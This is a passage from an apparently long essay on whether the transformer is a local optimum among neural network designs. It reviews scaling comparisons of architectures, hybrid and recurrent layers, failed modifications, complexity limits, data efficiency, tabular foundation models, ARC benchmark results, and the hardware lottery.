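The broadest comparison is that of Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models from ten families, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. The table gives the loss of the smallest and largest model in five families, and the slope of a line fitted to performance against compute. (These slopes are not the exponents of the scaling law above, but a larger one still means faster improvement.)

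| Architecture | Loss, smallest model | Loss, largest model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated units | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.32 |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, did slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size but clearly worse at the largest, where it also used more compute. Lightweight convolutions, which mix each word with its neighbours instead of using attention, were almost level with the standard transformer at the smallest size but far behind at the largest. At the largest size, the mixture of softmaxes had the lowest loss of the five architectures, but it used 75% more arithmetic than the standard transformer.

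All of these reversals favour the standard transformer. Its performance improved more steeply with compute than that of any other design tested, although it was often not the best at a particular size. Tay and colleagues conclude that large changes to attention are risky in an expensive training run, and suggest that this may be why most leading language models have stayed close to the original transformer.

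This finding may not be a general law. Each slope was fitted to only about five model sizes. The training set-up came from T5, a Google transformer, and the researchers say they scaled the largest mixture-of-experts model badly. The linear-attention model they tested, the Performer, had only 2.7% lower perplexity at the large size than at the base size, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. That result was fair for the Performer but is a poor guide to the linear layers developed later.

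### Hybrids across sizes

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested hybrids of attention and recurrent layers more carefully in *Olmo Hybrid*. They compared a transformer, a purely recurrent network built from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. They trained each architecture on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and measured the loss at five amounts of training for each size.

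The exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. When the group gave all three the same exponents, 0.22 for both weights and data, the hybrid had a lower data constant $B$, 83.7 against 94.9, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The constants for weights were too close to separate. If only $B$ differs, the hybrid needs fewer tokens by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$$

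whatever the size of the model. That is a worthwhile saving, but a fixed one.

Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why the exponent would stay the same. It treats language modelling as many separate skills, some common and some rare. A more expressive architecture can learn a larger share of them, which lowers the constants. But the frequencies of the skills still set the exponent, much as they do for the memorising learner.

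They separately project that the saving will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This projection comes from the fit in which every number can vary, where the differences between the designs are not statistically reliable. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the fit predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. The same fit projects that the purely recurrent network would need more data than the transformer at 1 billion weights but about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. If anyone trained a recurrent network that large and the projection held, its curve would cross the transformer's.

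Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion weights, and Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the loss on web text of Olmo 3, an otherwise similar transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, which makes it about 1.5 times as token-efficient. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of replacing full attention, because the group also changed a few training settings and the hybrid replaced attention that was already limited. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens.

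The scaling laws predicted the final loss of both 7-billion-weight models to within 0.3%. For a transformer with 32 billion weights they were off by 1.7%, more than the 1.4% difference between the two smaller models. So the small experiments justified building the hybrid at 7 billion weights, but they are not precise enough to show whether its advantage grows at larger sizes. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also fitted curves for hybrids and found that they consistently outperformed pure attention. A version with seven linear layers for each attention layer did well with large amounts of compute.

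The measured advantage of hybrids is therefore mostly a shift of the curve rather than a steeper slope. Only the LSTM comparison gives direct evidence that architecture can change the slope a great deal, and it compares the transformer with an older design. Nobody has shown that a newer architecture improves on the transformer's slope by a similar amount.

### Modifications that fail to transfer

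By 2021, few of the many published improvements to the transformer had caught on. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each modified model on the same text, with about as many weights or as much computation as a baseline transformer with 223 million weights, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

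Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Those that helped usually were minor changes, such as a new activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the group used for its tests. Errors in reimplementing the techniques probably don't explain these results, because the group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

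Tuning could explain more, because every modification had to use settings chosen in advance. The group examined this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Early in training it had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of 25 other configurations did better, and the best reached 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap to the baseline.

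Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications to a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline with three random seeds to see how much its score varied by chance. It averaged 48.3% on 12 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Seven modifications were indistinguishable from the baseline, six were worse and six were better.

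With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Two improvements remained after correcting for this. One, a new arrangement of normalisation, failed in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, added 0.9 points. It subtracts the average attention weight from each weight and sets negative results to zero, so words with below-average weights receive no attention.

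The title is slightly too pessimistic given the later results. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven of the more promising modifications, including Softpick, at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran the baseline only once at that size, but bad luck in that run is unlikely to explain differences that large, so several small changes probably do help. However, the best of the seven at the larger size had ranked only sixth among them at the smaller size.

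Results for attention residuals are harder to interpret. Moonshot AI uses them in the much larger Kimi K3, but in tests by Zhao's group they lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion weights and 6.7 points at 3 billion. They may need different training settings, or the version tested may differ from Moonshot's in some important detail. This is more likely than attention residuals helping only at very large scale, since one would then expect the deficit to shrink between the two sizes.

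### Optimisers and weak baselines

Research on optimisers shows how a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. New optimisers for language models are usually compared with AdamW, and their inventors have often reported large speedups. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimisers, and most of the claimed speedups disappeared once all of them were carefully tuned. The best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times AdamW's speed at 1.2 billion weights. The ranking also changed during training, so a comparison made too early could favour the wrong optimiser.

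*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared 11 optimizers under controlled conditions. Some beat a well-tuned AdamW for certain lengths of training, and others were consistently worse.

When a gain shrinks with size, the challenger wins the small tests but offers little advantage in the large ones, which is the reverse of the crossing-curves example. Small tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a method will do at larger sizes. Researchers are more likely to discover the overestimates, because they go on to train larger versions of methods that did well and rarely do so for methods that lost.

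### What the failures say about local optimality

These results suggest that the transformer is close to a local optimum for the changes researchers usually try. A few changes help a little, many make no difference, and some make performance much worse. Engineers have been adopting the helpful ones for years, so few easy improvements are left.

We would see the same pattern of failed modifications whether the transformer were the best possible design or only a local optimum. The failures are evidence only about designs similar to it. The LSTM also held up well against similar designs two years before the transformer appeared.

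Fixed settings also limit what these tests can show. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful improvement should work without special tuning, which is a sensible standard for an engineer adding one part to an existing system. But shared settings developed for the transformer suit the transformer, and someone looking for a very different design wants to know how well it performs with settings of its own. Of the eight designs in the table, a test with fixed settings covers only the three that change one thing. Trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer went further, but that is still very little compared with the years of tuning the transformer has had.

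### How to test a challenger fairly

The established method and the new one should be trained on the same data, with equal tuning and compute. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists the settings to tune for a serious AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the penalty on large weights and the limit on the size of each gradient. It also warns against putting the new optimiser at a disadvantage by running it with AdamW's settings.

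A fair comparison gives both architectures the same number of attempts, even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 20 runs will on average be nearly 0.4 points above the mean. A researcher who compares the best of 20 versions of a new architecture with one run of the baseline would therefore see, on average, a gain of that size even if the two were equally good. That is almost as large as several of the gains Zhao's group measured.

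The comparison also needs models of several sizes, covering as wide a range of compute as the researcher can manage. The researcher can fit a curve to the smaller models and record a prediction for the largest before training it, which tests the curve as well as the new architecture. Merrill and colleagues reduced the compute this takes. Normally each amount of training data needs its own run, because the learning rate has to fall towards zero at the end. They kept the learning rate steady for most of a long run and lowered it briefly at five points, which gave five usable measurements for each model.

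A model can have a serious weakness that barely shows in its loss. In Zhao's tests, a model that replaced softmax with a simpler function had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline, but its benchmark score was 16 points lower. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models with different proportions of linear and full attention. The proportion hardly affected the loss, but models with more full attention were much better at recalling details from the text. A study is more likely to catch this kind of weakness if it fits one curve to ordinary loss and another to predictions that depend on distant text, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does.

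Small diagnostic tasks are good for finding an architecture's faults, but success on them does not guarantee a better language model. Merrill and colleagues wrote short pieces of code in which a model had to look up one stored value, follow a series of changes, or do both. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up values but got worse as the number of changes grew. The recurrent network had the opposite problem, and the hybrid did well at all three tasks. The hybrid used their version of Gated DeltaNet, which allows an update to reverse the sign of a stored value. Without sign reversal, its accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% at 128 changes. Someone who had tested only the version without it might have blamed the whole idea of a hybrid.

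Finally, another group should repeat the test in its own code. Narang and colleagues recommend trying every modification in several unrelated codebases, because so many of the modifications that succeeded in their study had originated in their own codebase. Much of this needs only modest hardware. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors that were several generations old, and published the code. Each of the 1.2-billion-weight models in Zhao's study took about 16 hours on eight chips.

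Of the alternatives to the attention-only transformer, hybrids come closest to meeting this standard, because several groups have trained them at several sizes and found an advantage. Pathway tested the Dragon Hatchling at equal size but not at equal compute. Its code is public, so other researchers could compare the slope of its scaling curve with that of a tuned modern transformer.

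## What current networks cannot learn, or learn wastefully

Comparing architectures with one another can only rank designs that already exist. To find out whether a much better one might exist, researchers can compare current networks with something else that already does the same task, such as a child learning to talk, a ten-line sorting program or an older statistical method. A large gap proves that better performance is possible, but the cause could be the training method or the data rather than the architecture.

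### How many steps fit into one pass

A transformer sends every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works only from the output of the layer below, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 of these steps in a row before it produces its next token. A longer text gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it does not add layers.

A good model for this in complexity theory is the circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), transformers can only solve problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial. The gates can take majority votes, so these circuits can do a lot of counting. The result applies to a single pass, in which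 the model generates no intermediate tokens before it answers.

The class includes working out whether a list contains an odd number of minus signs, but it probably does not include following a long series of shuffles, such as 100 rearrangements of five cups in a row. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final order. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that tracking chess moves or evaluating programs is at least as hard as following these shuffles.

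The claim is only probable because, as of *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), nobody had proved that shallow circuits cannot follow the cups. The known lower bounds were too weak to prove it, and stronger ones would have been a breakthrough. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture behind the claim as widely believed.

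The limit is also looser than it sounds. A model can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. This takes 7 rounds for 128 rearrangements and 20 for a million, so the depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that even this slow growth probably takes transformers beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$, whereas a model of fixed depth would need an impractical width. A hundred layers may be enough to follow the cups through any text a model will ever be given, if gradient descent finds the pairing method. Other problems, such as running an arbitrary program, have no known shortcut of this kind.

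### What written steps and recurrent layers add

When a model writes a token and reads it back, information from the top layer re-enters at the bottom, so a chain of thought of 100 tokens gives the model 100 more passes in sequence. The benefit depends on the chain's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the model stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to recognise anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can. This includes the cups, which have only 120 possible orders. With $T$ steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates.

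He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned this into a prediction about trained models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

$$\text{ceiling}=\max_{C}\;\Pr\,[\,C(x)=y(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a random problem, $y(x)$ is its answer, and $C$ ranges over circuits of a given depth and polynomial size. Without the chain of thought, the model must answer in a single pass, so no training can raise its accuracy above the ceiling. For long sequences drawn from 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is 1 in 60, which is no better than guessing.

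Small transformers, most with four layers, behaved as predicted on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Some learned to write down the running result and were right at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues deleted what the models had written. Models that learned to answer directly succeeded only on short sequences, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

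The group also deleted the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and accuracy on two sets of contest mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as deleting the chain. By the end of the chain most of the computation is done, and the last pass only has to read off the answer. The mathematics results are weaker evidence about depth than the cup results, because nobody knows the ceiling for contest problems, and a model that has always been trained with a chain might do badly without one for other reasons.

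Recurrent layers can also overcome this limit. An LSTM can hold the current order of the cups in its state and update it at every token. However, Merrill and colleagues note that early linear designs, including Mamba, are confined to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ just as transformers are. Mamba can't follow a shuffle, roughly because it multiplies each stored number by its own decay factor, and such multiplications give the same result in any order.

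The delta rule can mix stored numbers. When there is no decay and nothing new to write, it multiplies the table by

$$I-\beta\,kk^T$$

With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, this can only weaken or erase what the table holds under the key $k$. With $\beta=2$, it multiplies what is held under $k$ by $1-\beta=-1$, so $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ swaps the stored pair (5, 3) to (3, 5). *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) explains that layers that allow negative factors can track ordered changes that a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot.

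Nonlinear recurrent networks can express still more, but they are harder to run in parallel than linear ones. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) finds that, under standard conjectures, the extra power requires additional parallel running time that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Whether the extra power is worth the longer running time in practice is an open question.

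This gap counts against the architecture because training cannot add layers to a forward pass. Letting the model write out intermediate steps has closed much of the gap, but somewhat wastefully. If each rearrangement of the cups takes one token to describe, a transformer that writes down their order after every rearrangement processes at least twice as many tokens as a recurrent network that tracks the order while reading, and it has to generate the extra tokens one at a time.

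### Longer inputs, and inputs in between

A network can have enough depth for a task and still learn a procedure that works only for some inputs. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) gives an example from CLRS-Text, a benchmark that presents classical algorithms as text. A transformer handled problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy on sizes in between was only 33%. Training it for twice as long did not fix this.

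Too little depth is an unlikely explanation, because the same network handled larger inputs. It seems to have learned something specific to the exact sizes in its training data. doubleAI partly blames gradient descent, which favors whatever lowers the loss fastest, including shortcuts that work only on the training data. The company raised accuracy at the in-between sizes to 79% by letting an AI agent add small programs to the network as layers during training. Since the company was promoting this method, a comparison with a simpler remedy, such as training on more sizes, would be useful.

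Earlier work had found similar failures with longer inputs. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Cem Anil and colleagues trained transformers on short problems and found that they did badly on longer ones, whatever their size. Showing a large model a few worked examples with written steps helped a great deal. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compared several architectures on 15 tasks. On the harder tasks, only networks with an added memory, such as a stack, generalised to longer inputs. All the networks learned by gradient descent, so the architecture must also matter.

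Training and architecture therefore both contribute to the problem, and scale alone hasn't removed it. Tools have helped more than scale. A model that writes and runs a sorting program correctly sorts lists of any length, even if its own layers could not. This works wherever a person or model can write the rule as code. But as doubleAI itself points out, hand-written rules don't capture the countless statistical patterns in large collections of data, and a network still has to generalise from those by itself.

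### How much text a child needs

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on little text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. LeCun's figure for a large language model's training text was 30 trillion tokens, or about 22.5 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. That is roughly 270,000 to 940,000 times as many words as the child hears by 12.

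The ratio is this large partly because leading models learn more than a language. They can also discuss tax law in several languages, and no 12-year-old has heard enough to do that. BabyLM makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text to 100 million words and testing mainly grammar and simple comprehension. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the first round's winners, which were modified transformers, scored higher than models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to present the text in order of difficulty, as a parent might, mostly failed.

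A transformer won again in the second round, in 2024. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Michael Hu and colleagues reported that entries that used more compute tended to score higher. So a model can partly make up for having less text by going over it many times. Children don't hear the same 100 million words hundreds of times, and from 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes.

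Karpathy's point that evolution gives animals a head start applies to the child too, but it also supports the case of those who criticize current architectures. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. The training text takes up nearly $10^{14}$ bytes, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome is therefore far too small to contain the missing text, but it can contain a plan for the brain, some innate tendencies and a set of learning rules. If evolution explains the gap, it may have done so by finding a better architecture, which is what people who suspect a local optimum are looking for. However, evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

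A stronger objection is that children also learn from their other senses. If we count what they see, as LeCun does, children take in much more data than the number of words they hear suggests. But nobody has yet shown that images can make up for having less text. In BabyLM's 2024 track for models that learn from both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baselines.

Small puzzle-solvers show that training methods still have room to improve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from only about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. Its 44% equalled the scores of two recurrent designs that had attracted attention for learning such puzzles from little data, scores that might otherwise have been credited to their architecture. Vakde's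 model scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

Scaling has widened the data gap between models and humans, because developers improve models partly by training them on more text. Giving a model tools doesn't reduce the amount of text it needed for training. Andrew Gordon Wilson told Goldblum and colleagues in 2023 that transformers were "relatively data hungry" and suggested building in mild assumptions about the data as a remedy. Humans are good evidence that some system can learn language from far fewer words, but we can't tell from them whether such a system would need a different architecture, a different way of training, or a body.

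### Tables of data

For years, neural networks did worse than an older method on ordinary tables, where each row might be a customer and each column an age, an income or a postcode. The older method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about single columns, and learns to correct the errors that the earlier trees have left:

$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\eta\,h_m(x)$$

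Here $F_m$ is the prediction after $m$ trees, $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose a house sold for 400,000 dollars and the current estimate is 300,000. The next tree puts the house in a group whose estimates are on average 80,000 too low. With $\eta=0.1$, the estimate rises to 308,000, and later trees are fitted to the remaining error.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux found that tree-based models outperformed neural networks on medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows, even without counting the trees' greater speed. The networks had trouble ignoring useless columns and learning functions with sudden jumps. A tree can represent a jump with a single split, such as whether income exceeds a tax threshold. At the time, gradient-trained networks seemed to have the wrong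 built-in assumptions for this kind of data.

Grinsztajn is now the first author of the report on a neural network that beats the trees. TabPFN learns from a very large number of artificial tables instead of starting afresh on each real one:

1. A program invents a rule that links some columns to an answer, and fills a table with data that follow the rule.
2. The network reads most of the rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts its weights, and the program moves on to another table.
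3. After training, a user gives the network a real table. The weights stay fixed, and the network predicts the missing answers in a forward pass.

Training in this way pushes the network towards the prediction that would be best on average if real tables came from the same source as the artificial ones:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi$$

Each $\varphi$ is a possible rule, and $D$ is the table the network has just read. Suppose only two rules are possible and, given the table, the first is three times as likely as the second. If the first rule gives a customer a 90% chance of renewing and the second gives 20%, the correct prediction for the chance of renewal is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%.

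*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that one forward pass of the model beats all other models on TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular methods, including tuned and combined versions. On tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, it also beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. These are the developers' own results, but other results also favor TabPFN-3. In June 2026, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* listed the best boosted trees 253 Elo points below TabPFN-3 on TabArena's 36 small datasets, which means TabPFN-3 would win about 81% of head-to-head comparisons.

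mindfulmodeler, in *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, puts the win rate of the newest such networks at about 83% on a different benchmark with 189 classification tasks. Other methods, trees among them, therefore still win about one time in six. In October 2026 Kalelioğlu, in *Tabular Models Benchmark*, ranked all nine pretrained networks in a test on 19 datasets above the three boosted-tree methods. One of those three also came out below logistic regression, a far simpler method, which makes one suspect that the trees had too little tuning.

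TabPFN's second version was already a transformer, so the old gap did not reveal a limit of transformers or gradient descent. Researchers had been training a new network on every table, and a single table contains too little data for a flexible network to learn which kinds of rule are plausible. Training across many tables supplied that knowledge. In 2022 it would have been reasonable, but wrong, to blame the architecture. TabPFN also somewhat supports the optimistic reading of the data gap, since it learns a new table from few rows after long training on other material, much as evolution may have prepared the child.

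### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks to measure how well a system learns rules it has never seen. People find them easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a researcher on abstraction, told Goldblum and colleagues that no AI system came close to human performance on the original set.

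By late 2026 that gap had closed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, which consists of small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. When Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every game and leading systems scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 reached 99.9% in September.

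Some of that jump came from the software around the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced GPT-5.6's low score partly to the official test program. The score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize now publishes scores for a standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and for one that uses such features.

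| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory explains most of the difference between the columns. Mitchell's 2023 list of what transformers lacked began with long-term memory of their own experiences. For these games at least, developers have supplied that memory outside the network, by saving the model's reasoning between moves, without redesigning the network itself.

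GPT-6 Astra achieved its high scores without trying every possible move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model with about 500 members of the public. The model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept compact, algebra-like notes on each object's position and the moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols.

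Smaller open models have also improved a lot on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the best score on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which ran an open language model on four modest graphics processors without internet access. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another revised their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

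ARC scores are therefore no longer evidence against gradient-trained networks. OpenAI does not publish GPT-6.2's full design, so its result can't be credited to the transformer in particular. The benchmark is also narrow. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not regard a score of 100% as proof of general intelligence. The benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

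Chollet can still claim he was partly right about how machines would solve his puzzles. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games in July, when the best score on the semi-private games was under 8%.

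## Do better methods lose because of hardware, software and habit?

A child learns to talk from far fewer words than any language model, so a better learner is possible, but no alternative to the transformer has yet produced a better language model. The simplest explanation is that nobody has found the right design. Another is that people found good designs but abandoned them, because the chips and software of the time ran them badly or because researchers were more familiar with another method. If that happens often, the transformer's dominance is weak evidence of its merit.

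### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network.

Most of the parts of deep networks existed by the end of the 1980s. Researchers had invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and used it in 1989 to train a deep convolutional network. Yet the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Hooker blames the delay mainly on processors. An ordinary processor (CPU) is good at complicated sequences of instructions, but it works through them more or less one at a time and fetches data through a single narrow channel. Training a network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers, which splits into many small, independent calculations.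 Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for video games and films, do many of these calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software favoured other methods too. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules. Anyone who wanted a neural network usually had to write it in a low-level language.

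Neural networks did win in the end, so they were only delayed. Deep networks also needed large labelled image collections, and ImageNet appeared only in 2009, so a GPU might not have helped much in 1990. Hooker accepts that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. Still, anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have badly underrated them, and the chips that later improved those results existed because people wanted better games. An idea that needs a chip with no other market could wait much longer.

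A new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to Hooker's figures from 2019 and 2020. That investment pays off only if people use the chips for more than three years. A chip designer therefore has to guess what models will look like five or six years ahead, and the safe guess is that they will still multiply large tables of numbers.

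### Capsule networks on existing compilers

A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. In a capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2017, each unit outputs a small list or table of numbers, which can describe the angle and position of part of an object as well as whether that part is present. They aimed to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do.

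Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. The problem was the software between the model and the chip. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch get their speed from a small set of kernels, routines that engineers have tuned by hand for particular chips. None of the standard kernels could perform a capsule convolution. An ordinary convolution adds up weighted numbers. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) explains that a capsule convolution does the same with small tables of numbers, and that the output tables can have a different shape from the input tables.

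A researcher could use a compiler to generate a new kernel. When Barham and Isard tried this for a conventional convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. Building the capsule operation from existing kernels was the easiest and fastest method available, but it copied and rearranged about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

They describe numerical software as stuck in "a local basin of performance and programmability." One example is a feature that would let programmers refer to the dimensions of a table by name instead of by number. Language designers have trouble testing it because the kernels expect a fixed order, and kernel engineers have no reason to support it because no language uses it. Neither group gains by changing first, just as the laboratory in the table of eight designs gained nothing by changing only its architecture or only its hardware.

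Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional networks if both had used well-optimized kernels, and slow code makes it harder to find out. If each experiment takes eight times as long, a researcher who had time for 80 can run only 10, and will probably stop before finding the settings that work.

### Moving code from one chip to another

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how much researchers lose when they move between chips. They took 63 to 65 functions, both common and rare, from each of three popular frameworks and ran short tests of each function on a GPU and a TPU.

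| Framework | Functions that failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Functions that failed wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. Most functions in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU. Popular functions were no less likely to fail than rare ones, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU. A newer GPU had almost the same failure rates as an older one, so the problem was not disappearing with newer chips.

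A real training run would probably slow down less than these tests suggest, because the tests were short and one-time steps such as compiling the code took up much of the measured time. One PyTorch sorting function went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948, while two-dimensional convolution, the core of most image networks, took only 46% longer. The software also dates from 2022 and 2023. Google trained very large transformers on TPUs during those years, so a laboratory with enough engineers can get around such problems. They matter more to a small group with an unusual idea and nobody to rewrite its code.

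### How a worse technology can take the whole market

Besides its hardware advantage, an established method improves as people use it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that this alone can lock an economy into the worse of two technologies, even if everyone choosing between them is perfectly rational.

Suppose laboratories choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order, and never switch. Half start out preferring A and half B. Each earlier adoption makes a technology worth 2 more to the next laboratory, because the tools are better and more people know how to use them. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ laboratories have already chosen A and B, the next laboratory values the two technologies as follows.

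| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that prefers A | $20+2n_A$ | $15+2n_B$ |
| Laboratory that prefers B | $10+2n_A$ | $21+2n_B$ |

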